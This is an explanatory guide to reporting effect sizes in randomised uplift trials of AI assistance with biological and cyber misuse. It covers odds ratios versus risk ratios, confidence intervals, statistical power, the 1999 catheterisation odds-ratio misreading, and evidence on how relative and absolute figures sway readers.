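# How to report effect sizes in trials of AI help with biological and cyber misuse

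## What an uplift trial measures, and the numbers it produces

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI model. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model, leave the other with ordinary resources such as web search, and compare how well the groups do the same task. Researchers use this method in education, law and software engineering as well as in safety work, where the tasks stand in for misuse, such as steps towards a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network.

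*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift": some bodies count any increase in human performance, others count only help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the term to differences between versions of a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because it suggests a gain, although the effect can be zero or negative.

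### Why developers and governments test people

Testing a model by itself is much cheaper than running a trial. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful output. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats both as evaluations of the model and reserves controlled trials for measuring the model's effect on human performance.

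A dangerous answer from a model does not necessarily enable a dangerous act. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises stop once harmful content appears, so they don't test whether a user could have acted on it. Reports of such exercises also rarely include a baseline, meaning what a motivated person could have managed with a search engine. If the same material is easy to find online, the model may have added very little.

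Models now outperform human experts on many tests of biological knowledge, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes, but it is uncertain whether those scores carry over to a real laboratory. Much laboratory skill is tacit and acquired over years at the bench, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the transfer of this skill as part of what a trial has to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that people who think physical obstacles matter most will probably accept nothing short of a trial in which participants do physical work.

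Developers have also worded their commitments in terms of help to people. OpenAI has promised to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic has promised to find out whether its models "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon. A benchmark score cannot establish either kind of help. Governments also want to know who benefits. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* because evidence that AI was getting better at cyberattacks did not make clear how much attackers below expert level stood to gain.

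### How a trial is built

An uplift trial first decides at random which participants get the model. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who do not, so comparing users with non-users would mix those differences with the effect of the model. With random assignment, the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and statistical methods can account for such differences.

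The control group is not given AI access and usually relies on the internet. In the pilot study that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes, one group had ChatGPT o1 plus the internet and the other had only the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, observes that search engines now include AI-generated text and that control participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Such exposure to AI makes the groups more alike and tends to shrink the measured effect. Some researchers therefore restrict the control group to roughly the online resources of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to reveal cases where the participant merely passes on the model's answer.

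Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a harmless task as a proxy. The participants are proxies too, often students or professionals in place of real attackers. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on routes the study left out.

Finally, someone has to judge the work, either as a success or failure or with a rubric score, which grades a written plan or protocol against a list of criteria. Participants know whether they have an AI model, and those who expect it to help may work differently, but researchers can keep the graders from knowing who had it. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies in safety and other fields with their interviewees. All but one were randomised trials with an AI group and a control group, and the median study had 110 participants.

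### Four ways to state one result

Suppose 200 novices attempt a laboratory task. Ten of the 100 with only internet access succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who also have an AI model.

The success rate is the share of a group that succeeds, here 10% without AI and 20% with it. The control group's rate, 10%, is the baseline success rate. The odds are successes divided by failures, which gives 10 to 90 (0.11) without AI and 20 to 80 (0.25) with it.

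| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2.0 | 0.99 to 4.05 |
| Risk difference | 20% − 10% | 10 percentage points | 0.2 to 19.8 points |
| Odds ratio | 0.25 ÷ 0.11 | 2.25 | 0.99 to 5.09 |

The names come from medicine, where the outcome is often a death or a disease. "Risk" means the probability of the outcome being counted, which in an uplift trial is success at the task. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The risk difference, also called the absolute effect, is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it.

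All three correctly describe the same 200 people. Participants with AI were twice as likely to succeed, and their odds of success were 2.25 times as high, but they were not 2.25 times as likely to succeed. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, call reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio "quite common" in published work. When a treatment makes the outcome more frequent, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, so this mistake exaggerates the effect.

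Vaccaro and colleagues propose that uplift trials use a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as their main measure. They argue that readers without training can understand it and that it allows comparison across different tasks. However, the ratio doesn't show the baseline. A ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 1 success to 2 in every 100, from 10 to 20, or from 40 to 80.

### How much could be chance

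Another 200 novices would probably not produce exactly 10 and 20 successes. The last column of the table therefore gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the risk difference it runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the invented trial's results are compatible with a gain too small to matter and with one almost twice as large as the trial found. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that "95%" describes the method and not the single interval. Over very many trials whose assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

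The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed, assuming that AI access makes no difference and that all the other assumptions of the test are true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A null result is one with a p-value above 0.05.

The invented trial's result is borderline, and whether it counts as statistically significant depends on the method used to analyse the same data. A chi-squared test, a common approximate method, gives a p-value of 0.048, which is significant. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that many researchers prefer for small counts, gives 0.073, which is not. The intervals in the table are also inconsistent, because the one for the risk difference just excludes zero, while those for the two ratios just include 1, the value that means no effect.

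So it would be odd to judge whether AI helped by whether the result was "significant". A p-value of 0.073 does not mean that AI had no effect, or that there is a 7.3% chance it had none. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. Participants made some errors less often with effect estimates and confidence intervals than with p-values, but error rates stayed high.

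A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If AI access truly raises success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people per group has a power of only about 50%. Reaching 80%, a common target, takes about 200 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, which in this example would take about 330 per group. With 110 people in all, the median trial size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, the power would be about 30%. Trials that compare average scores often need fewer people, but when the outcome is success or failure, a small trial will probably give a null result even if the model helps.

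Researchers also usually measure more than one outcome. They might record whether each novice finished the whole task and also time twenty separate steps. Even if AI made no difference to any of the steps, about one of the twenty would come out statistically significant by chance. To guard against this, researchers name one result in advance as the trial's main test, called the primary outcome. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies medicine's main checklist for trial reports, it should be the outcome that matters most to the people concerned and the one the researchers used to set the size of the trial.

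### Inflating and hiding

Reports of such a trial can err in two opposite directions. One is inflation, which makes a modest or uncertain gain sound large. A press release on the invented trial could say that AI makes novices "2.25 times as likely" to succeed, which is false, or that it "may quadruple" their chances, which reports only the top of the confidence interval. Even "AI doubles success" inflates the result if the release doesn't say that the interval extends down to no effect.

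The same press office could also hide a gain that matters. It could choose Fisher's test and report that the trial found no significant uplift, or say that four out of five people failed even with AI. On a harder task, where the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, it could report a gain of two percentage points and omit that the rate tripled. Or it could publish no number at all.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a sentence template that helps prevent both errors. For this trial, it would read roughly: "Among novices attempting this laboratory task, AI access raised the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 19.8) compared with internet access alone, over the period of the trial, and any claim about other people or tasks needs more evidence."

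Researchers disagree about whether it is more important to guard against false alarms or missed risks. The same guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. At that threshold, the invented trial would have only about 20% power. For misuse research, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, and that strict statistical corrections can hide real risks. A strict threshold makes it harder to inflate an effect but easier to hide one. Both papers recommend reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, and the choice of threshold matters less when readers can see them.

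Critics of the AI companies usually suspect them of exaggerating the danger. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers the alleged motives (hype, distraction from present harms, rules that would shut out smaller rivals) and rejects them all, partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried and partly because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair answer to the charge of insincerity, but any particular number may still be exaggerated, since people who sincerely fear a danger also want others to take it seriously.

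A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to withhold results, because under the companies' own safety frameworks evidence of serious uplift can lead to extra safeguards or delay. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains that companies declare their models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion, even though the models often appear to perform strongly. There can also be good reasons to withhold results. Details of a biological trial may be hazardous, and of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers expected three never to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. An outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons applied.

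*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites an analysis of 190 medical trials in which authors' financial ties were associated with positive results, with an odds ratio of 3.23 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.1). An odds ratio of 3.23 does not mean that positive results were 3.23 times as likely, and an association does not prove misconduct. The finding also does not apply directly to AI trials, because the incentives differ. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to show an effect, whereas an AI developer may prefer a large effect when it is selling the model and a small one when it is defending the decision to release it.

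## How odds ratios, risk ratios and risk differences diverge

To work out from an odds ratio how many people succeeded, a reader also needs the baseline success rate.

Call the baseline success rate p0, the success rate with AI p1 and the odds ratio OR. The odds of success without AI are p0 / (1 − p0), and with AI they are OR times as large. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, become 0.25 / 1.25, which is 20%. Doing this to the odds with AI, and then multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 1 − p0, gives

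p1 = OR·p0 / (1 − p0 + OR·p0)

For a risk ratio the conversion is simply p1 = RR·p0. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists both formulas. An odds ratio of 4 leads to very different results at different baselines:

| Baseline success rate | Success rate with AI | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 points |
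| 5% | 17.4% | 4 | 3.5 | 12.4 points |
| 25% | 57.1% | 4 | 2.3 | 32.1 points |
| 50% | 80.0% | 4 | 1.6 | 30.0 points |

With an odds ratio of 4 and a baseline success rate of 1%, AI almost quadruples the number of successes, but only about three more people in every hundred succeed. At a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio raises the number of successes by 60%, and thirty more people in every hundred succeed. The risk difference is largest at a baseline of one third, where the success rate doubles to two thirds. It then shrinks, falling to only about seven percentage points at a baseline of 90%.

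### When an odds ratio can stand in for a risk ratio

The two ratios are linked by a simple identity, which Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, used to defend odds ratios in a study of a rare event:

OR = RR × (1 − p0) / (1 − p1)

The fraction at the end compares the two failure rates. If hardly anyone succeeds in either group, both failure rates are close to 100%, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. In Rosendaal and Reitsma's example, risks of 1% and 2.5% give a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 2.54, a negligible difference.

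Many textbooks say an odds ratio can be read as a risk ratio when the outcome is rarer than 10%, which *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025) describes as the usual cutoff. The outcome has to be rare in both groups, so the rule can fail if a reader checks only the baseline. For example, if 5% of novices succeed without AI and the odds ratio is 20, then 51% succeed with AI and the risk ratio is about 10, half the odds ratio.

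*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a randomised trial of subsidies for malaria tests. With the subsidy, 73.8% of people with a fever took a test, compared with 51% without the subsidy. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. Treating the odds ratio as a risk ratio would imply that 138% of people with the subsidy took a test (2.7 × 51%), which is impossible.

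Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use odds ratios. A case-control study recruits people who already have a disease and people who don't, so it cannot measure the risk of getting the disease. Of the three measures, it can estimate only the odds ratio. Logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for factors such as age or experience, also produces odds ratios. But a randomised trial observes the success rate in each group directly, so researchers can always report both rates.

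### Counting successes or failures

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. The risk ratio for success is only 1.1, but the failure rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The statistician Mindel Sheps wrote in 1958 that researchers must decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) quotes her and gives an example in which treatment for high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.6 but multiplies the chance of avoiding one by only 1.05.

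The odds ratio doesn't have this problem. With success rates of 90% and 99%, it is 11 for success and 1/11 for failure, so both versions give the same information. The risk difference is nine percentage points either way, and only its sign changes. A ratio of rubric scores does have the problem, because the ratio of marks lost is not simply the inverse of the ratio of marks gained.

An odds ratio of 11 is also close to the tenfold drop in failures. When success is common, failure is the rare outcome, so the odds ratio approximates the factor by which the failure rate falls. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, say that the odds ratio drastically overstates a small effect when success rises from 96% to 99.5%, where the risk ratio is 1.04 and the odds ratio is 8.3. They are right about a single attempt at a task, but the effect is no longer small if someone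 has to complete ten such steps in a row. If each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing all ten rises from 66% to 95%.

If uplift trials counted failures instead of successes, an effect on a hard task would be easy to hide. In the earlier example, the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, so the failure rate falls from 99% to 97%, and a developer could truthfully report that AI reduced failures by 2%.

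### Why subgroup odds ratios do not average out

The odds ratio for a whole trial can differ from the odds ratio in its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same odds ratio and the same share of participants assigned to AI. Suppose half the participants are beginners with a baseline success rate of 20%, half are experienced with a baseline of 80%, and researchers assign half of each group to AI. If the odds ratio is 4 in both groups, AI raises the success rate from 20% to 50% for beginners and from 80% to about 94% for experienced participants. The overall success rate rises from 50% to about 72%, which is an odds ratio of about 2.6.

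| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20% | 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 30 points |
| Experienced | 80% | 94.1% | 4 | 1.2 | 14.1 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 72.1% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 22.1 points |

For the whole trial, the odds ratio is only about 2.6. There is no confounding, because the AI and control groups contain the same mix of beginners and experienced people and do not differ, apart from AI access, in a way that affects success.

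The overall baseline is 50%, where an odds ratio of 4 would require a gain of 30 percentage points. But nobody in the trial has a baseline of 50%. The beginners gain 30 points, while the experienced participants gain only 14 because they start so close to the ceiling. The average gain is 22 points, and a rise from 50% to 72.1% corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.6.

A measure is collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The risk difference is collapsible, and here the subgroup values of 30 and 14.1 average to 22.1. The risk ratio is also collapsible if subgroups with higher baselines get more weight. The odds ratio is non-collapsible, because here it is 4 in both subgroups but 2.6 overall. Xiao and colleagues reproduce an example in which treatment also adds the same 20 points in each of two subgroups, and the odds ratio is 2.67 in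 both but 2.25 overall.

Both 4 and 2.6 are correct. The first is a conditional odds ratio, which compares people with the same level of experience, and the second is a marginal odds ratio, which compares the whole AI group with the whole control group. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), a defence of the odds ratio, says that non-collapsibility is to be expected and "is not a bias". That is correct for a single trial, but combining or comparing odds ratios of different kinds causes problems. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that standard methods for pooling trials assume that every trial estimates the same conditional effect, and that pooled odds ratios can be biased when the trials don't.

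Mixed logistic regression suits trials in which each participant answers many questions. It allows each participant, and often each question, to have a separate baseline. The resulting odds ratio is conditional, meaning that it compares the odds of success for the same participant on the same question with and without AI. It is further from 1 than the odds ratio calculated from the two groups' overall success rates.

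The gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios grows as the baselines vary more widely. Xiao and colleagues use an approximation for pooling medical trials that also works for participants within a trial. They divide the logarithm of the conditional odds ratio by √(1 + 0.35σ²) to get the logarithm of the marginal odds ratio, where σ is the standard deviation of the baselines in log odds. If the conditional odds ratio is 4 and σ is 1, most participants have baselines between about 27% and 73%, and the marginal odds ratio is about 3.3. If σ is 2, that range widens to between about 12% and 88%, and the marginal odds ratio is about 2.5.

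Putting a mixed model's odds ratio and the overall baseline into the conversion formula will therefore usually overestimate the success rate with AI. In the trial of beginners and experienced participants, an odds ratio of 4 and a baseline of 50% would give 80%, but the true figure is 72.1%. Converting each subgroup separately and then averaging the results gives the correct figure. Readers who see a model-based ratio, such as the "4.16 times" from a trial on biology test questions, should first look for the two groups' actual success rates.

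### The cardiac catheterisation study

The best-known case of a misread odds ratio began with *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The experiment tested whether doctors recommend cardiac catheterisation less often for women and for black patients than for men and white patients with the same symptoms. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to look for narrowed arteries.

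The researchers recruited 720 doctors at two medical conferences. Each doctor watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70), wore identical gowns, read from the same scripts and made the same hand movements. The doctors also saw test results and risk factors, which varied independently of the actor, and then decided whether to refer the patient.

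Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. By coincidence, they also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. In their abstract, Schulman and colleagues reported each comparison as an odds ratio of 0.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.9).

Newspapers and television reported that doctors were "40% less likely" to refer women and black patients. ABC's *Nightline* devoted a broadcast to the study. The White House held meetings and there was talk of congressional hearings, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* summary of July 1999. A trade report, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), stated that black women "received just 40% of the referrals" that white men received. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* avoided the mistake and printed the rates of 91% and 85%, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* summary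 of February 1999.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a correction in the same journal that July. They divided the referral rates, 84.7% by 90.6%, to get a risk ratio of 0.93, which means doctors referred black patients 7% less often than white patients, and women 7% less often than men. The odds ratio was much further from 1 because referral was very common.

Apart from the use of odds ratios, they objected that the averages for "women" and "black patients" made it look as though white women and black men also received fewer referrals. As Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* recounts, doctors referred white men, black men and white women at the same rate, 90.6%, and only black women at a lower rate, 78.8%. Woloshin added that most of the gap came from one actress, who played the older black woman. Schulman and colleagues had reported a separate odds ratio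 of 0.4 for black women and called the findings "most striking" for them, but the headlines were about race and sex in general.

The journal's editors accepted the blame, writing, "We should not have allowed the use of odds ratios in the abstract." They also wrote that the study's evidence of racism and sexism "was overstated". Schulman and colleagues conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion, but *Nightline* declined to broadcast a correction.

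"7% less often" was a fair correction of "40% less likely", but it is selective because it counts referrals and averages over black men and white women, whom doctors referred as often as white men. For black women compared with white men, the risk ratio for referral is 0.87, a gap of nearly 12 percentage points. Doctors did not refer 9.4% of white men and 21.2% of black women, so they passed over black women more than twice as often. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists said at the time that the difference mattered however one reported it. But Schwartz and her colleagues argued that catheterisation carries risks and that referring almost 90% of patients was implausibly high, so the patients without a referral had not necessarily received worse care. Readers need all four referral rates to follow this argument, not just an odds ratio of 0.6.

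### How often journals get it right

Mistakes of this kind are still common. In *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* (2021), Chu, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 400 articles that used odds ratios, 100 from each of four journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Nearly all the articles dated from 2010 to 2019. The researchers checked whether each article explained the size of the effect in words. For an odds ratio of 1.5, they accepted "a 50% increase in odds" and rejected "50% more likely".

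Of the 400 articles, 306 printed the odds ratio without explaining it. The other 94 tried to explain it, but 54 of them (57%) got it wrong, so only 40 articles (10% of the sample) gave a correct explanation. Most of the errors came from reading the odds ratio as a risk ratio. One article described households as "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine, but 78.2% of the comparison households already knew about it, and the actual risk ratio was about 1.24.

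The survey left out studies with a single predictor, which are mostly trials, because they can report the rates directly. Randomised trials seem to do better. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined trials published in five leading medical journals in 2008 and found 193 with a yes-or-no primary outcome. Only 24 of them gave an odds ratio for that outcome, but in five of those 24 it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

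### Which measure carries over to a new baseline

Doctors often apply a trial's effect to patients at higher or lower risk than the trial's participants. That works only if the effect measure is portable, meaning it stays the same when the baseline changes. Safety researchers would like to apply uplift results in the same way, for example from students to trained biologists, or from an easy task to a hard one.

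Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that the odds ratio is portable, unlike the risk ratio, and that trials should stop using the risk ratio. They show that when the odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. In their hypothetical example about smoking and lung cancer, the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11 while the odds ratio stays at 2.42. They also analysed 140,620 trials from the database of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and found no relationship between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

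A risk ratio of 3 cannot hold at a baseline success rate of 50%, because the success rate with AI help would have to be 150%. An odds ratio never leads to an impossible probability, so it could be the same at every baseline.

The derivation does not show that the odds ratio is constant in practice. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call it circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant, then shows that the odds ratio is constant in that model. They are right, because the smoking example fixes the share of smokers among people with and without cancer, which fixes the odds ratio. If the example fixed the risk ratio instead, the odds ratio would vary.

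The analysis of 140,620 trials does not settle the question either, because it mixes thousands of different treatments. A doctor needs to know whether the odds ratio for one treatment changes with the baseline. In their 2020 paper, Xiao and colleagues therefore examined each of 40,243 meta-analyses, which combine several studies of one question. In nearly half of them, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline was above 0.5 or below -0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, with higher odds ratios at lower baselines.

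That evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the meta-analyses contained only three studies, and with three to five studies a correlation that strong arises by chance between 33% and 42% of the time. Chance correlations also tend to be negative, because the baseline and the odds ratio are both calculated from the control group's result. A control group that happens to do badly makes the baseline look low and the odds ratio look high. The critics' data probably do contain real variation, but less than the headline figure suggests.

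*Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) compared all three measures in 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. About 56% showed no variation between studies beyond chance with either odds ratios or risk ratios, compared with 48% with risk differences. So the odds ratio had no visible advantage over the risk ratio, and the risk difference seemed the least stable. The latter finding is uncertain, because the statistical tests are not equally good at detecting variation on each scale. *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* concludes that such comparisons cannot show that one scale varies more than another.

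Non-collapsibility is another problem for Doi and colleagues. Suppose they are right, and AI multiplies every individual's odds of success by exactly 4. The odds ratio will be 4 in a trial that recruits only the beginners from the earlier example, but 2.6 in a trial that recruits both beginners and experienced people. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations, where the conditional odds ratio carries over between populations but the marginal odds ratio does not. When the simulated treatment instead multiplies everyone's risk by a constant, the marginal risk ratio does carry over.

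The more useful question is how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues prove that for any effect measure there is some process that makes it the natural description of the treatment's effect. Two invented examples show what this could mean for uplift:

- A task has two stages, and AI doubles the chance of passing the first stage, from 40% to 80%, but does not affect the second. Overall success then doubles whether the second stage is easy or hard, so the risk ratio is constant at 2.
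- AI rescues one in five of the people who would otherwise have failed. Success rises from 5% to 24% on a hard task and from 50% to 60% on an easier one. The failure rate always falls by a fifth, while the risk ratio drops from 4.8 to 1.2 and the odds ratio from 6 to 1.5.

Nobody knows in advance which of these, if either, resembles the help that a model gives in a laboratory or on a computer network, and the choice can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises success from 50% to 80%, and we want to predict its effect on a much harder task with a baseline of 1%. Applying the trial's risk ratio of 1.6 gives a success rate of 1.6%, applying its odds ratio of 4 gives 3.9%, and applying its risk difference of 30 percentage points gives 31%.

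The two camps agree more about reporting than about theory. Doi and colleagues want researchers to convert odds ratios into probabilities at a stated baseline risk before anyone interprets them. Xiao and colleagues want trials to report the baseline risk next to whichever measure they use, along with any sign that the effect changes with that risk.

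## How readers react to relative and absolute figures

Most experiments on how people read effect sizes come from medicine. Researchers describe the same treatment result to different groups in different formats, then ask how large the benefit seems or whether they would accept the treatment. If an osteoporosis drug cuts the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%, the relative risk reduction (one minus the risk ratio) is 50%, and the absolute risk reduction is five percentage points. The number needed to treat is 20, meaning that 20 people must take the drug to prevent one hip fracture.

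This example comes from Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a review of 35 studies that made 83 comparisons between formats. The table gives the pooled results as standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the format named first scored higher, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

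| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

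A difference of 0.66 in persuasiveness means that the average reader of a relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of the people who read an absolute one. The persuasion results held when Akl and colleagues kept only the high-quality comparisons. The evidence that relative figures make an effect look larger than absolute figures do is less certain, since that interval starts barely above zero. Readers seemed to understand the two formats equally well, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. None of the studies measured what readers did afterwards.

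The review found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so medical training did not seem to help. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Perneger and Agoritsas asked doctors and patients whether a new drug with more side effects was effective. When they presented the fall in deaths as a relative reduction, 94% of doctors and 90% of patients agreed that it was, compared with 68% and 67% when they presented the same fall as two percentage points.

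### How wording changes the apparent size of an effect

The largest recent synthesis is Making Numbers Meaningful, a review of research up to 2020 on how patients and the public read health figures. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) cover the experiments on differences between probabilities in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, which includes 205 findings from 101 studies. Seventeen of the findings concern whether a relative reduction makes people more willing to act than a pair of rates or the difference between them. In 14, the relative reduction made people more willing, and the other three showed no significant difference. Benda and colleagues also rate the evidence that relative figures make effects look larger as "strong". That rating rests on only two findings, so the wide interval in the Cochrane review is a better guide to the uncertainty.

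The table applies their other health findings to an invented uplift trial in which AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. It suggests how people might react to different descriptions of the trial.

| Wording | Likely reaction | Evidence in health |
|---|---|---|
| "AI tripled the success rate" | More willing to act than with two rates or a difference | Strong (17 findings) |
| "On top of the 1 in 100 who succeed anyway, AI adds 2 more" | Less concerned than with "1 in 100 without AI, 3 in 100 with it" | Moderate (2 findings) |
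| "One more person succeeds for every 50 who get AI" | Less willing to act than with familiar formats | Strong (7 findings) |
| "AI cut failures from 99% to 97%" | Less willing to act than when the sentence counts successes | Strong (3 findings) |

In medicine, people find a treatment more attractive when they are told the chance of the bad outcome ("reduces deaths from 10% to 5%") than when they are told the chance of the good one ("raises survival from 90% to 95%"). Doctors in Perneger and Agoritsas's trial reacted the same way. When they read about a fall in deaths, 68% judged the drug effective, compared with 52% when they read about the equivalent rise in survival. In a misuse trial, the bad outcome is that participants succeed at the task, so a report that gives failure rates would probably worry readers less than one that gives success rates.

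Relative figures persuade more, but people calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities, according to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*. They conclude that no format is best for every goal. The goal of an uplift report should be understanding, which favours printing each group's success rate over printing a ratio and a baseline for readers to combine. In an experiment that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% of patients who saw a baseline risk and a relative reduction could identify the absolute benefit. The same study found that 57% of patients would choose a medicine described in relative terms, compared with 15% when it was described in absolute terms.

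### An experiment on a live news story

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in a study and were judging hypothetical treatments. Farmer and colleagues instead worked with the BBC on two versions of a real news story from March 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version said that people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week had a 50% lower chance of the condition. The other said that about 9 in 100 of them had it, compared with 19 in 100 people who ate less than one portion. The website randomly assigned readers to a version, and each version ended with a link to a survey. The analysis included 1,093 people.

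Among those who read the relative version, 189 had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median estimates were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the truth, but only because individual errors cancelled out. About 97% of these readers got the risks wrong, and the median error for the higher risk was 11 percentage points. Thirty of the 189 gave figures that implied an increase in risk. Readers of the absolute version had a median error of zero, but they only had to remember the numbers.

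Readers rated the relative and absolute versions of the story about equally interesting and clear, though journalists sometimes worry that absolute numbers will bore or confuse people. Readers of the relative version rated it less clear only if the survey had first asked them for the absolute risks. Before that question, many had probably not noticed that the story left those risks out.

The participants chose to take the survey and were older and better educated than the general population. Some readers' browsers could show only the absolute version, so not everyone was randomly assigned. Farmer and colleagues also doubt that median estimates would be accurate for obscure risks, such as a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. That doubt is stronger for uplift trials, because most people have some idea of how common memory problems are, but few know how often a novice with internet access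 completes a virology procedure. They can therefore infer very little from "AI doubled the success rate".

Press releases often leave out the base rates. Woloshin and Schwartz found that only 55% of medical journals' press releases comparing two groups gave them.

### The 1995 pill scare

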